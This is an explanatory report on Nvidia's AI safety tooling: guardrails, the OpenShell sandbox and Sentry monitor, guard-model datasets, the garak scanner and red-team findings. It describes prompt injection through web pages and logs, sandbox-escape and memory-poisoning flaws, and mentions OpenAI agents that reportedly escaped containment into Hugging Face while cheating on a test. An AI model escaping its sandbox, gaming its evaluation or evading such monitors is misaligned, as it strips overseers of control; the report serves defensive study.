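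Results from outside tests are more mixed. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) tested NeMo Guardrails with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and reported F1 scores, which combine the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. NeMo Guardrails scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on five sets of attacks, and between 0.64 and 0.99 on five sets that measured whether filtering interferes with normal use. The average response took 0.7 seconds in the attack tests and 1.0 seconds in the others.

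*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested the toolkit's default rails in a security-monitoring system, where a language model reads log entries that may contain an attacker's instructions. Without rails, the model identified 50 of 200 malicious entries. With them, the system caught 189 (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one harmless entry (0.1%).

The median delay rose from 0.31 seconds to 14.14. This comparison exaggerates the delay the rails would add to a chatbot, because the unprotected model only had to classify each entry, while the protected system made three longer calls to a language model one after another. But it also shows that speed depends heavily on the set-up. Nvidia's half-second figure comes from small dedicated models, so a company that installs the default rails shouldn't expect the same speed.

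A detection rate of 94.5% can still be too low against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 5.5% chance of getting through, the attacker would have about a two-thirds chance of succeeding within 20 attempts.

### Faster rails and checks for agents

Much of Nvidia's recent work on the toolkit has gone into reducing delay. Version 0.15 let input rails run in parallel with one another, and output rails do the same, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The user then waits only for the slowest rail instead of for each in turn, so three rails that take 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 seconds add half a second rather than a full one.

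Nvidia has since added a second engine, IORails, built for speed. It can use speculative generation, in which the model starts writing its reply while the input rails check the message. If a rail blocks the message, the software discards the reply, which wastes some computing. If the input checks take 0.5 seconds and the reply takes 2 seconds, the total wait falls from 2.5 seconds to 2. Speculative generation works only when the application waits for the complete reply.

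Most chatbots stream a reply, showing it as the model writes, which feels faster to the user. Output rails can check the reply in pieces as it arrives, but a rail that checks one piece may miss a problem that becomes clear only later, when the user has already read the beginning.

According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, the fast engine cannot run dialog rails. The bank's Colang rule therefore needs the original engine, which the software selects automatically. The bank could use a topic classifier on the fast engine instead, but then it could not prescribe each step of a conversation.

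Both engines can also check an agent's tool calls, meaning its requests to use other software, and the results. If a web page contains a prompt injection, a check on the results might catch it before the model reads it. If that check misses it, a check on the next tool call might block the harmful action.

Version 0.24 fixed a flaw that sometimes made earlier versions count an unreadable answer from a content-safety model as a successful check, so a message could pass because the check had malfunctioned. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for that version say the software now reports such errors, and that the fast engine blocks a streamed reply if an output check malfunctions. A company that had tested its rails only when everything was working could easily have missed the flaw.

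### Why more rails may not be enough

A classifier learns from past attacks, so it may not flag a request disguised in a new way. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) reports that Nvidia's jailbreak detector was trained on 17,085 examples, but people can phrase a request in far more ways than that.

A second check helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks will get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second check adds delay but no protection. Rails that send similar prompts to the same language model probably share many of its weaknesses.

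Nvidia's own security testers are sceptical of relying on such checks for agents. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that they found attackers routinely get past prompt-based guardrails and models acting as judges. The testers recommend restricting what an agent can reach, including its network connections and access to passwords.

Like other guardrails, NeMo Guardrails does not protect against someone who downloads Ultra to misuse it, since that person can run the model without the rails.

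### OpenShell limits what an agent can do

Nvidia launched OpenShell at its GTC conference in March 2026 (Waters, 2026, *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents*). OpenShell is a free runtime, the software environment in which an agent runs. It puts each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area of a computer with limited access to everything outside. The operator writes a policy listing what the agent may use, and OpenShell enforces it from outside the agent's process.

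NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* separates "behavioral controls", which influence what an agent tries to do, from "infrastructure controls", which determine what it can do. Refusals and most guardrails are behavioral controls. OpenShell is an infrastructure control, so an argument that persuades the model has no effect on the policy OpenShell enforces.

NVIDIA describes four layers of protection:

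| Layer | What it does | Can the operator change it while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Blocks reading and writing outside approved folders | No |
| Network | Blocks connections to unapproved destinations | Yes |
| Processes | Stops the agent from gaining administrator rights or making dangerous system calls | No |
| Credentials | Gives the agent placeholders instead of real passwords or keys | Yes, with some exceptions |

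In the earlier example, an Ultra agent opens a web page containing hidden instructions to download and run a program. OpenShell's restrictions apply whether or not it detects the attack. If the attacker's server isn't on the approved list, the download fails. If the program arrives some other way, it runs under the same restrictions as the agent, so it can't read private keys stored outside the approved folders. The agent holds only a placeholder for each credential, which OpenShell replaces with the real one when a request goes to an approved service.

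An agent could also try to escape its limits by creating helpers. In Nvidia's design, each helper gets its own sandbox, and its permissions cannot exceed the maximum set by the parent agent's policy.

These restrictions can't check whether a permitted action is wise. If the bank's agent is allowed to make payments, a hidden instruction could still lead it to pay the wrong person through the approved payment service. Nvidia acknowledges that policies can be wrong and that allowed services can have unwanted effects. For agents that change live systems, it recommends independent checks and human approval of high-impact actions. The protective layer that Li and colleagues tested on Ultra addresses part of this problem because it can compare an action with the user's request.

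### NemoClaw and the flaws researchers found

Setting up a sandbox takes some expertise, so Nvidia also offers NemoClaw, which installs the always-on assistant OpenClaw with a single command. Nvidia says NemoClaw combines open models such as Nemotron with OpenShell and a set of security and privacy policies. This gives Nemotron users a safer starting point than an unrestricted agent, if the sandbox and the software around it are sound.

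Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reported that Nvidia published fixes for 18 vulnerabilities in NemoClaw and OpenShell on 25 August 2026. Two of those in OpenShell scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity. One of the two allowed an escape from the sandbox, which would let an agent avoid the restrictions that are the main reason to use OpenShell. Another, less severe vulnerability allowed requests to bypass a network policy on Linux.

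Outside researchers also showed that, on some Windows set-ups, a malicious web page could plant lasting instructions in the local model behind NemoClaw, according to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026). Nvidia rated the flaw as high-severity and patched it, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). The attack went through the software that serves the model, not through the sandbox. OpenShell's limits should still apply to an agent whose model has been altered this way, but the agent could misuse anything it was allowed to access.

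Finding and fixing flaws is normal for security software, and open code makes them easier to find, but some of the remaining gaps are in the design. Trend Micro, a security company, points out that NemoClaw has no defence against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that an agent stores and acts on weeks later. By then, the original attack may have disappeared from the logs. This gap matters more as Nvidia promotes agents with memory. In September it published a guide to building one with NemoClaw, listed in NVIDIA's *OpenShell*. Trend Micro also objects that there is no cryptographic proof that the model running in the sandbox is the one the company approved.

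### The claim about the Hugging Face attack

On 28 September 2026, Nvidia combined OpenShell with a monitoring system called Sentry to form the Open Agent Safety Platform. Sentry runs on a separate Nvidia processor, the BlueField-4, so an agent that takes over the main computer doesn't automatically control the monitor. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to escape (TechSpot, *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue*). Nvidia told CBS News that more than 100 organisations were using the platform (*Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents*).

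Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told reporters that the platform could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July if frontier labs had used it during early model evaluations. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the claim, since it sells the processors and had agreed to buy Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, because limits on network access would apply even to an agent trying to cheat on its test. But OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was already supposed to contain them, and as recently as August OpenShell had a flaw that allowed a similar escape. A separate monitor might catch an agent that gets out, though Nvidia would need to show this in a realistic test with capable agents trying to evade the monitor.

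Nvidia could test its own Nemotron models for dangerous capabilities with their refusals removed. The test would need the conditions in Nvidia's strictest recommended security profile, which is for red-team runs and models without guardrails. That profile calls for blocking communications by default, automatic quarantine and the strongest isolation.

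## Nvidia's guard models and the data behind them

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Companies can run one as a check inside NeMo Guardrails, and Nvidia also uses guard models to filter training data. Nvidia's newest guard model, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, came out in June 2026. In an example from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), a user sends a photo and asks how to steal money from the place it shows, and an assistant refuses. The guard model labels the prompt unsafe and the response safe, and lists illegal activity as the category.

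### How to make a guard model

A developer needs four things:

1. A taxonomy, which is a list of hazards with rules for what belongs under each. Nvidia's rules on violence, for example, forbid helping someone plan an attack but allow discussion of historical events.
2. Labelled examples. People read prompts and responses and mark each one as safe or as one or more of the hazards.
3. An existing language model to fine-tune. Nvidia uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones.
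4. A threshold. The model gives the word "unsafe" a probability, and the operator decides how high that must be before the software blocks a message. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages and blocks more harmless ones.

### The Aegis datasets

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) described Nvidia's first dataset of this kind in *AEGIS*. They took prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had Mistral, an open model, answer them. Twelve annotators labelled 26,541 examples, with at least three people on each, and agreed about 74% of the time. Some of the disagreement was probably over which of two similar hazards fitted best. Even so, this much disagreement makes small differences between models' scores hard to interpret.

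*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which has 34,248 samples. About half are prompts alone and half are prompts with responses. Mistral had complied with many of the harmful requests, so the researchers added 5,200 refusals generated by Google's Gemma 2. The paper repeats the 74% agreement and the 86,736 annotations reported in 2024. But three annotations for each of 34,248 samples would total more than 100,000, so both figures probably describe the older dataset.

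The annotators labelled whole conversations, so a conversation counted as unsafe if a user asked for something harmful, even if the assistant refused. The researchers therefore had three language models vote on whether the responses in unsafe conversations were themselves safe. Without those votes, the guard model's F1 score on one test of responses fell from above 0.75 to 0.51.

The taxonomy has 23 categories. Twelve are core hazards, such as violence, harassment and illegal weapons, and nine are narrower hazards, such as malware, fraud and manipulation. The remaining two are "other" and "needs caution". When nothing else fitted, annotators chose "other" and described the problem in their own words. Nvidia then grouped these descriptions into the nine narrower hazards.

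Nvidia built the Aegis dataset so that companies could train commercial products on it. Meta has not released the training data for its rival guard model, Llama Guard, so outsiders cannot check that data for gaps as they can with Aegis.

### "Needs caution", and the defensive and permissive versions

Annotators used "needs caution" for text too ambiguous to call safe or unsafe. It accounts for about 13% of the labels in the 2024 dataset. Before training a guard model, a developer has to decide whether to count such text as unsafe, which produces a defensive model, or as safe, which produces a permissive one.

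Ghosh and colleagues trained both versions from Llama Guard in 2024, using 11,000 examples:

| Guard model | SimpleSafetyTests, accuracy | OpenAI Moderation, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 | Aegis test set, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, before Nvidia's training | 87% | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Permissive | 98% | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Defensive | 100% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

The defensive version scored 100% on SimpleSafetyTests, but every prompt in that set is harmful, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would score the same. The permissive version did better on the OpenAI and ToxicChat datasets, which mix harmful and harmless examples.

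The better version depends on the product, since a games company might tolerate dark humour that a bank would not. In all their 2025 experiments, Ghosh and colleagues treated "needs caution" as safe and left the defensive version for later work. Alibaba's guard model has a similar middle label, "controversial", according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The finished model outputs that label, so each customer can decide whether to block such text. Nemotron 3.5 outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", so a customer who wants a different balance has to change the threshold or write a policy.

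### From Aegis to Nemotron 3.5

| Guard model | Year | Starting model | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis defensive and permissive | 2024 | Llama Guard, 7 billion parameters | Nvidia's taxonomy |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Separate labels for prompt and response |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Nine languages |
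| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 2026 | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Twelve languages, images and custom policies |

The 2024 paper also proposed running several guard models together. The software picks one at random for each message, in proportion to its weight, and updates the weights when someone supplies the right answer:

New weight = old weight × e^(−0.05 × loss)

A guard model with a loss of 1 on a message loses about 5% of its weight, so the software gradually relies more on the most accurate model. The method needs a steady supply of correct answers, which came from GPT-4 in the experiment. Nvidia's later releases are single models.

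For v3, Nvidia turned the English data into 386,661 samples in nine languages without any new human labelling. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) first had a language model find examples tied to a particular culture, such as jokes about a religious group, and rewrite them for the target culture. They then translated the text with Google Translate, translated it back, and dropped any sample whose back-translated English no longer had the same safety label. They acknowledge that some of the rewriting was superficial and that a fixed taxonomy can miss harms specific to one culture.

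Nemotron 3.5 combines two intermediate models, one for images and one for custom policies. For a custom policy, the customer lists what to allow and forbid, and the guard model can write a short reasoning trace before its answer. Nvidia's example is a user who asks which supplements might lower their cholesterol. The question is unsafe under the standard taxonomy but safe under a policy that allows general health advice. Reasoning does not reliably help. In Nvidia's tests, it raised the score for a game developer's policy from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered the score for a film producer's from 0.86 to 0.73.

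### Nvidia's own results

The F1 scores below come from Nvidia's 2025 paper, except for the first row, which comes from the Nemotron 3.5 card. WildGuard is a guard model from the research institute Allen AI.

| Guard model | OpenAI Moderation, prompts | WildGuardTest, prompts | WildGuardTest, responses | XSTest, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Not reported | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
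| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| WildGuard | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

V2 scores close to WildGuard, which has the advantage of training data similar to three of the four tests. Ghosh and colleagues give Llama Guard 3 an average of 0.764, but its four scores average 0.790. V2 averages 0.808, so it leads Llama Guard 3 by about two points rather than four. Nemotron 3.5 is not much better than V2 in English, but it is half the size and handles far more kinds of input.

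Joshi and colleagues report that v3 has an average F1 of 84.2 out of 100 across nine languages, compared with 83.1 for PolyGuard-Qwen, 78.7 for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and 63.9 for Llama Guard 3. Two of the eight tests behind that average use Nvidia's own data and two use PolyGuard's. On the other four, v3 leads PolyGuard-Qwen by a wider margin, 87.7 to 85.2.

Images are a weak point for Nemotron 3.5. On MM-SafetyBench, a test of harmful requests with images, it has an accuracy of 55% and an F1 of 0.71. These scores are consistent with a test in which every example is harmful and the model misses 45% of them.

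### Independent results

V3 has done less well in outside tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. V3 classified 60.7% correctly, compared with 85.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B. It passed 89.8% of the harmless prompts but caught only 44.8% of the harmful ones. It also sometimes wrote harmful content instead of classifying the request.

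About three quarters of Young's harmful prompts were known jailbreaks, for which Nvidia offers a separate detector. But Nvidia also trained v3 on jailbreaks and reported an F1 of 91.8 out of 100 on its own jailbreak prompts. The gap suggests that v3 learned Nvidia's examples better than it learned to recognise jailbreaks in general. Qwen3Guard has a similar weakness. Its accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on ones Young had newly written.

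*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems, including v3, mostly on clearly harmful or clearly harmless text. V3 was not in the leading group for either prompts or responses. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of harmful prompts with no false alarms. PolyGuard-Qwen, which v3 had narrowly beaten in Nvidia's tests, was in the leading group for responses. Both independent results are for v3, so Nemotron 3.5 could do better or worse.

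### What 95% accuracy means in practice

About half the examples in a typical benchmark are harmful, but in most products harmful messages are rare. Suppose a guard model is right about 95% of harmful prompts and 95% of harmless ones, and one prompt in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 prompts:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Allowed | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
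| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 blocked prompts (1.9%) are harmful. The model's F1 is 0.04 here, but it would be 0.95 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A program that allowed every prompt would catch no harmful ones but still be 99.9% accurate.

When harmful prompts are this rare, reducing false alarms matters more than catching a few more harmful prompts. Raising the detection rate to 100% would catch five more, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would spare about 4,000 honest users. NVIDIA estimates Nemotron 3.5's false-alarm rate from three sets of ordinary questions about images. The rate is 0.1% for scientific diagrams, 3% for exam questions and 6% for scanned documents. If the model still caught 95% of harmful prompts, about half of the prompts it blocked would be harmful at the 0.1% rate, but fewer than 2% would be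 at the 6% rate. A company should therefore measure false alarms on its own customers' messages before letting a guard model block anything automatically.

### Topic control and jailbreak detection

Nvidia's topic-control model checks whether a message is on topic for the conversation, so that a bank's assistant does not write poems, for example. The task resembles content moderation, but the model flags off-topic messages instead of unsafe ones. Ghosh and colleagues added 1,080 topic-control conversations to the Aegis data and found that the guard model got better at applying rules that were not in its training data. Its F1 score for a new medical advice category rose from 0.90 to 0.94.

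The jailbreak detector looks for attempts to trick a model, whatever the subject, so it can flag harmless questions that are phrased as jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues found that every dedicated jailbreak detector they tested wrongly flagged more than 25% of such questions on average.

### What a category label cannot measure

Guard models classify the subject and intent of a text but don't measure whether it would help someone build a weapon. The policy that Ghosh and colleagues used in 2024 puts biological and chemical weapons under "Guns and Illegal Weapons", along with arguments for and against owning firearms, so a guard model that followed it would put an opinion on gun control in the same category as a working method for making nerve agent.

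A separate CBRN category, like the one in BELLS-O, solves only part of the problem, because it would include both correct and incorrect instructions. One of the published Aegis examples is a rambling and mostly useless answer to a question about posting a bomb. The annotators labelled it as illegal weapons and criminal planning, and under the same rules they would have given an expert's answer the same labels. Four of the twelve annotators had engineering backgrounds and the other eight came from creative writing. They could recognise a dangerous request, but nobody asked them to judge whether the answer would work. Waibl and colleagues likewise did not check whether the harmful claims in their test responses were true, because a guard model's task doesn't depend on their accuracy.

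The opposite error, labeling a harmful request safe, is harder to prevent. A question about why a cell culture keeps dying mentions no weapon, and almost everyone who asks it has a legitimate reason, so a good guard model should label it safe even if this user is growing a pathogen for a weapon.

A high score on Aegis therefore shows that a Nemotron model usually avoids harmful subjects, but it can't replace a dangerous-capability evaluation.

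## The garak vulnerability scanner and Nvidia's AI red team

Guardrails and guard models protect a system while it runs. Nvidia maintains garak, a free program, to find weaknesses beforehand. It sends a language model up to thousands of hostile prompts and counts how often they work. Nvidia also has an AI red team of security specialists and data scientists who attack the company's own AI systems.

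### Where garak came from

*garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a vulnerability scanner for language models, the Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. It is similar to Nmap, which security testers have long used to send data to the machines on a network and work out from the replies what is running on them. Before garak, testers who wanted to try a published attack often had to adapt research code written for one experiment, and many learned about new attacks from Twitter and Discord.

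When the paper appeared in June 2024, three of its five authors, including Leon Derczynski, worked at Nvidia. The paper linked to code under the account "leondz", apparently Derczynski's own. The code is now in Nvidia's account, and Derczynski leads the project with the NeMo Guardrails team, according to NVIDIA's *Leon Derczynski*. Volunteers outside the company also contribute.

### One probe, from prompt to score

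Six kinds of component do the work, as NVIDIA describes them:

- Generators connect garak to the system under test, which can be a downloaded model, a paid service or a complete chatbot.
- Probes supply prompts designed to expose a particular weakness.
- Buffs change the prompts before garak sends them, for example by paraphrasing or translating them.
- Detectors check each reply for the failure that the probe is looking for.
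- Harnesses run the probes with the right detectors.
- Evaluators turn the results into scores.

One of the probes tests for invented software packages. Language models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices this can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. With made-up numbers, a test for this problem would run as follows:

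1. The harness loads the probe, which contains 20 requests for Python code.
2. The generator sends each request to the model five times, because the same prompt can produce different replies. This gives 100 replies.
3. The detector looks up the packages named in each reply in PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. If a package is missing from the registry, the reply is a "hit", meaning that the model failed. Otherwise it is a "pass".
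4. The evaluator counts 8 hits and 92 passes.

Pass rate = passes ÷ replies checked = 92 ÷ 100 = 92%

The attack success rate is the remaining 8%. The run produces a full log, a separate log of the hits and a summary web page, according to NVIDIA's *Reporting*.

### When the detector is wrong

The pass rate is only as good as the detector. NVIDIA's *Detector Quality Metrics* gives two measures of its quality. Precision is the share of reported hits that are real, and recall is the share of real hits that the detector finds. If the package detector had a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%, the true number of hits in the example would be:

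Real hits = reported hits × precision ÷ recall = 8 × 0.75 ÷ 0.6 = 10

The true pass rate would then be 90% rather than 92%. The two kinds of error partly cancel out here, but they don't always. With perfect precision and the same recall, for example, there would be about 13 real hits.

Some errors follow from how a detector works. If an attacker has already registered an invented package name, a detector that checks the live registry will find the package and pass the reply, although this is the most dangerous case. Another detector looks for a marker that one family of jailbreak prompts instructs the model to include in its answer, so it would pass a harmful answer that leaves out the marker.

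Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that keyword detectors catch only the failures they were written for. They therefore added trained classifiers for failures such as toxic language, but warn that measuring a detector's accuracy may require new human labels for every model. Microsoft had the same problem with PyRIT, its own red-teaming toolkit. Song (2026) recounts in *Scoring Scorers* that early versions looked for a leaked password or the word "Sorry", and that Microsoft later used language models as judges. These judges can assess unfamiliar replies, but they also make mistakes.

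### Whether 92% is a good score

Some probes are much harder than others, so a pass rate means little by itself. Nvidia runs the same probes on a group of recent models and compares the new result with theirs, a process set out in NVIDIA's *Calibration*. The comparison is a z-score:

z = (model's pass rate − group's average pass rate) ÷ group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores vary. If the group averages 80% with a standard deviation of 6 points, a model with 92% has a z-score of +2 and is well above average. If the group averages 97% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same 92% gives −2.5, which is poor.

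A model can have a good z-score and still be weak, because the score only compares it with other models. If the group passes only 40% of the time, a model that passes 52% may look excellent while failing nearly half its attempts. Nvidia partly deals with this by sorting probes into tiers. In the top tier, which is mainly for security risks, either a low pass rate or a low z-score is a warning. In the second tier, only a low z-score is. How much a third-tier result matters depends on how the customer will use the model.

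Nvidia also offers a single overall score, but calls it "lossy and difficult to make comparable" because the score changes with the settings. In the 2024 paper, Derczynski and colleagues wrote that it would be "pointless to attempt to treat garak results as a benchmark", because every user tests different things and a failure in one product may not matter in another. Calibration and an overall score make garak more like a benchmark than its creators wanted. This seems a reasonable concession to companies choosing between two models, provided they test both with the same probes and settings.

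### What a high pass rate leaves open

If a model passes all 100 attempts in a probe, and those attempts were a random sample of similar prompts, its true failure rate on such prompts is probably below about 3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. But an attacker looks for a prompt that works rather than choosing at random from garak's collection, and the result doesn't limit how often a different kind of attack would succeed.

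The collection of prompts is also public, so developers can train their models on it. A model may then learn to refuse those prompts without becoming much harder to attack in other ways.

For this reason garak includes probes that adapt. In one, a small attacking model converses with the target to elicit toxic text. Derczynski and colleagues trained the attacker, a version of GPT-2, on conversations in which people had succeeded in doing this. It drew toxic replies from all seven models they tested, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. They noted that their training conversations, published by Anthropic, were already stale because other developers had used them to teach models what not to write. Garak can therefore save its successful attacks and use them to retrain the attacker.

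Even so, Nvidia's researchers and the security company Lakera later cited garak as an example of a toolkit built on fixed attacks. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) regard such collections of attacks as a baseline check that becomes less useful as agents grow more capable. For example, Nemotron 3 Ultra did very well on the fixed tests in Ubicloud's study but much worse against new attacks.

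A low pass rate is more informative than a high one, because each correctly detected hit is an attack that works. A developer can reasonably use garak to find reasons to delay a release, but a clean result is not enough to justify releasing the model.

Garak is still under active development. Version 0.14.0 came out in February 2026 with redesigned reports, according to AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools. In 2024 the probes were only in English, but the documentation now covers translation. Users can also connect it to agents and to applications protected by NeMo Guardrails. The 2024 paper excluded flaws in the surrounding system, such as poor access controls, which are a large part of what Nvidia's red team looks for.

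### The AI red team

*Introduction to the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (Pearce and Lucas, 2023) presented the team to the public in June 2023 but did not give its founding date. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025) listed ten members, including Derczynski and Erick Galinkin, who co-wrote the garak paper, and Kai Greshake, who co-wrote early research on indirect prompt injection.

People can find attacks that no scanner contains. According to NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, a study of red teamers found that their work is manual, never malicious and done in teams, and that it seeks out a model's limits. By that definition, a garak run is not red teaming, even though the name stands for "Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit". Good human testers, however, are scarce and expensive.

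The team works under information security, the part of Nvidia that protects its systems and data. Its introduction names three kinds of risk: a technical compromise, damage to Nvidia's reputation and a breach of legal or other requirements. NVIDIA divides an assessment into four phases:

| Phase | What the testers look for |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | What the system consists of and how to reach it |
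| Technical vulnerabilities | Ordinary software flaws, such as a server without a password |
| Model vulnerabilities | Ways to fool a model, copy it, poison its training data or extract that data |
| Harm and abuse | Harmful uses of the model, bias and poor performance in some settings |

Most of this concerns the whole system and how Nvidia builds it. For example, some file formats for storing models can carry hidden programs. The team suggests allowing these formats during development but blocking them elsewhere, so a malicious file can't reach a live service.

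### The flaws the team keeps finding

By 2024, the team had tested dozens of systems. At that year's Black Hat security conference, Nvidia security architect Rich Harang said insecure plugins and indirect prompt injection were among the biggest problems, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024).

In October 2025, NVIDIA published the team's three most significant findings about applications built on language models:

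- The application runs code that the model has written, without isolating it. Anyone who can influence the model may then be able to run commands on the company's computer.
- The application searches documents without proper permissions. Users may see files they shouldn't, or an outsider may plant instructions in a document or email that the model will read.
- The application displays links and images from the model's output. A hidden instruction can make the model put private data into an image's web address, and the user's browser sends that data to the attacker when it loads the image.

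In July 2026, the team reported on agents it had tested over the previous six months. Four flaws recurred: anyone could talk to the agent, the agent could run arbitrary code, nothing restricted its network connections, and it could read passwords and keys in plain text. NVIDIA gives the example of agents that held one employee's credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network, so a colleague could act with that employee's permissions. Agents that ignored strangers were much harder to test.

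Models of ordinary ability can have these problems, and a better model would only partly solve them. In both posts, the team mainly recommends changes the company deploying the system must make, such as setting strict permissions and using a sandbox.

### Levels of autonomy

The red team also classifies systems by how freely the model can decide what happens next. The levels below come from NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*.

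| Level | How the system works | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request goes to one model | Ordinary security for online services |
| 1 | Several steps run in a fixed order | Arrange the steps so that untrusted data can't reach a sensitive tool |
| 2 | The model chooses between paths at fixed points | Check every path, isolate or clean untrusted data, and consider human approval |
| 3 | The model makes and revises its own plan | Track and clean untrusted data, and consider human approval |

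Level 3 systems are hard to secure because they have so many possible paths. A level 2 system with three yes-or-no decisions has at most 8 paths, and an engineer can check them all. A level 3 agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰ paths, or nearly 10 million.

For such agents, the team recommends taint tracing. Once an agent has read something untrusted, such as a web page, the system marks everything that follows as suspect. It then blocks sensitive tools or requires a person's approval to use them. A bank's agent could still answer questions after reading the page, but it couldn't make a payment without approval.

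The red team stresses that more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more risk. The risk comes mostly from an agent's tools, so a highly autonomous agent with no sensitive tools can be fairly safe. Nvidia's risk assessment, by contrast, gives any fully autonomous product the highest score, even a shop camera that can do very little. The red team's approach seems a better guide to security because it also considers what the product can affect.

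### The 2025 agent study

Ghosh and colleagues tested a complete agent, Nvidia's AI-Q research assistant. None of the ten red team members listed that August co-wrote the paper, but two people who co-wrote Nvidia's risk assessment did. The assistant searches the web and a user's documents, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report. A 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model does the summarising. The assistant follows a mostly fixed sequence, so it is well below level 3.

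The first experiment used 22 scenarios. In eight, the user made an improper request, such as asking for a report on producing an illegal drug. In the other 14, the user asked for something harmless, but a source contained hidden instructions. The researchers wrote or generated 21 attacks for each scenario and ran each attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. They scored every run at three stages, on a scale from 0 for a failed attack to 1 for a complete success.

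| Source of the attack | Average score after the first summary | Average score in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Hidden instructions in a source | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Refining the report removed many of the hidden instructions' effects, probably because the instructions had little to do with the topic. It didn't help when the harmful request was itself the topic. Ghosh and colleagues say the two later stages reduced the risk from hidden instructions by 68% and 65%, but those figures appear to be the shares that remained, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is 0.17. If so, each stage removed only about a third.

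An attacker who keeps trying is also more likely to succeed than the averages suggest. In 19 of the 22 scenarios, at least one of the 105 runs succeeded completely. Adding rules to the agent's final prompt halved the average score for a few attacks that inserted links or irrelevant text, but each of those attacks still succeeded at least once.

Two features of the method affect how far to trust the scores. The researchers inserted the hidden instructions directly into the search results, which helped them find the weak stage, but a real attacker would first have to get the agent to find the malicious page. GPT-4.1, a language model, judged most of the scenarios. In a sample of 99 outputs, its score exactly matched a person's 76.8% of the time. It was too lenient somewhat more often than too strict, so the true risk may be slightly higher.

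The second experiment tested defences against harmful requests from users. It used 2,200 attacks, 200 in each of 11 categories such as violence and hate. A DeepSeek model had disguised the attacks as scientific research topics. Without extra protection, 24.0% succeeded. Adding prompt rules and a small guard model, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, reduced this to 3.7%.

That is a large improvement, but the paper describes no attempt to adapt the attacks to the new defences. The three models the researchers considered as judges agreed only 66% of the time, so the exact figure of 3.7% is uncertain.

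Nvidia published the records of 10,796 runs, including normal runs for comparison. Each record contains the agent's inputs, outputs and intermediate steps, so outsiders can dispute the scores and see at which step an attack began to affect the agent. Nvidia has also made the method available to its customers. Version 1.4 of its NeMo Agent Toolkit includes a sample shopping agent with red-team tests that developers can adapt, according to Lakera's *Red Teaming Agentic Capabilities in NVIDIA NeMo Agent Toolkit*.

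### How outsiders report flaws

Anyone can report a flaw in an Nvidia product through the company's product-security page, which Simkin and colleagues link to in their plans for managing AI incidents. Nvidia announces flaws and fixes in security bulletins, and the same plans call for using the bulletins to warn other developers about severe hazards in a model.

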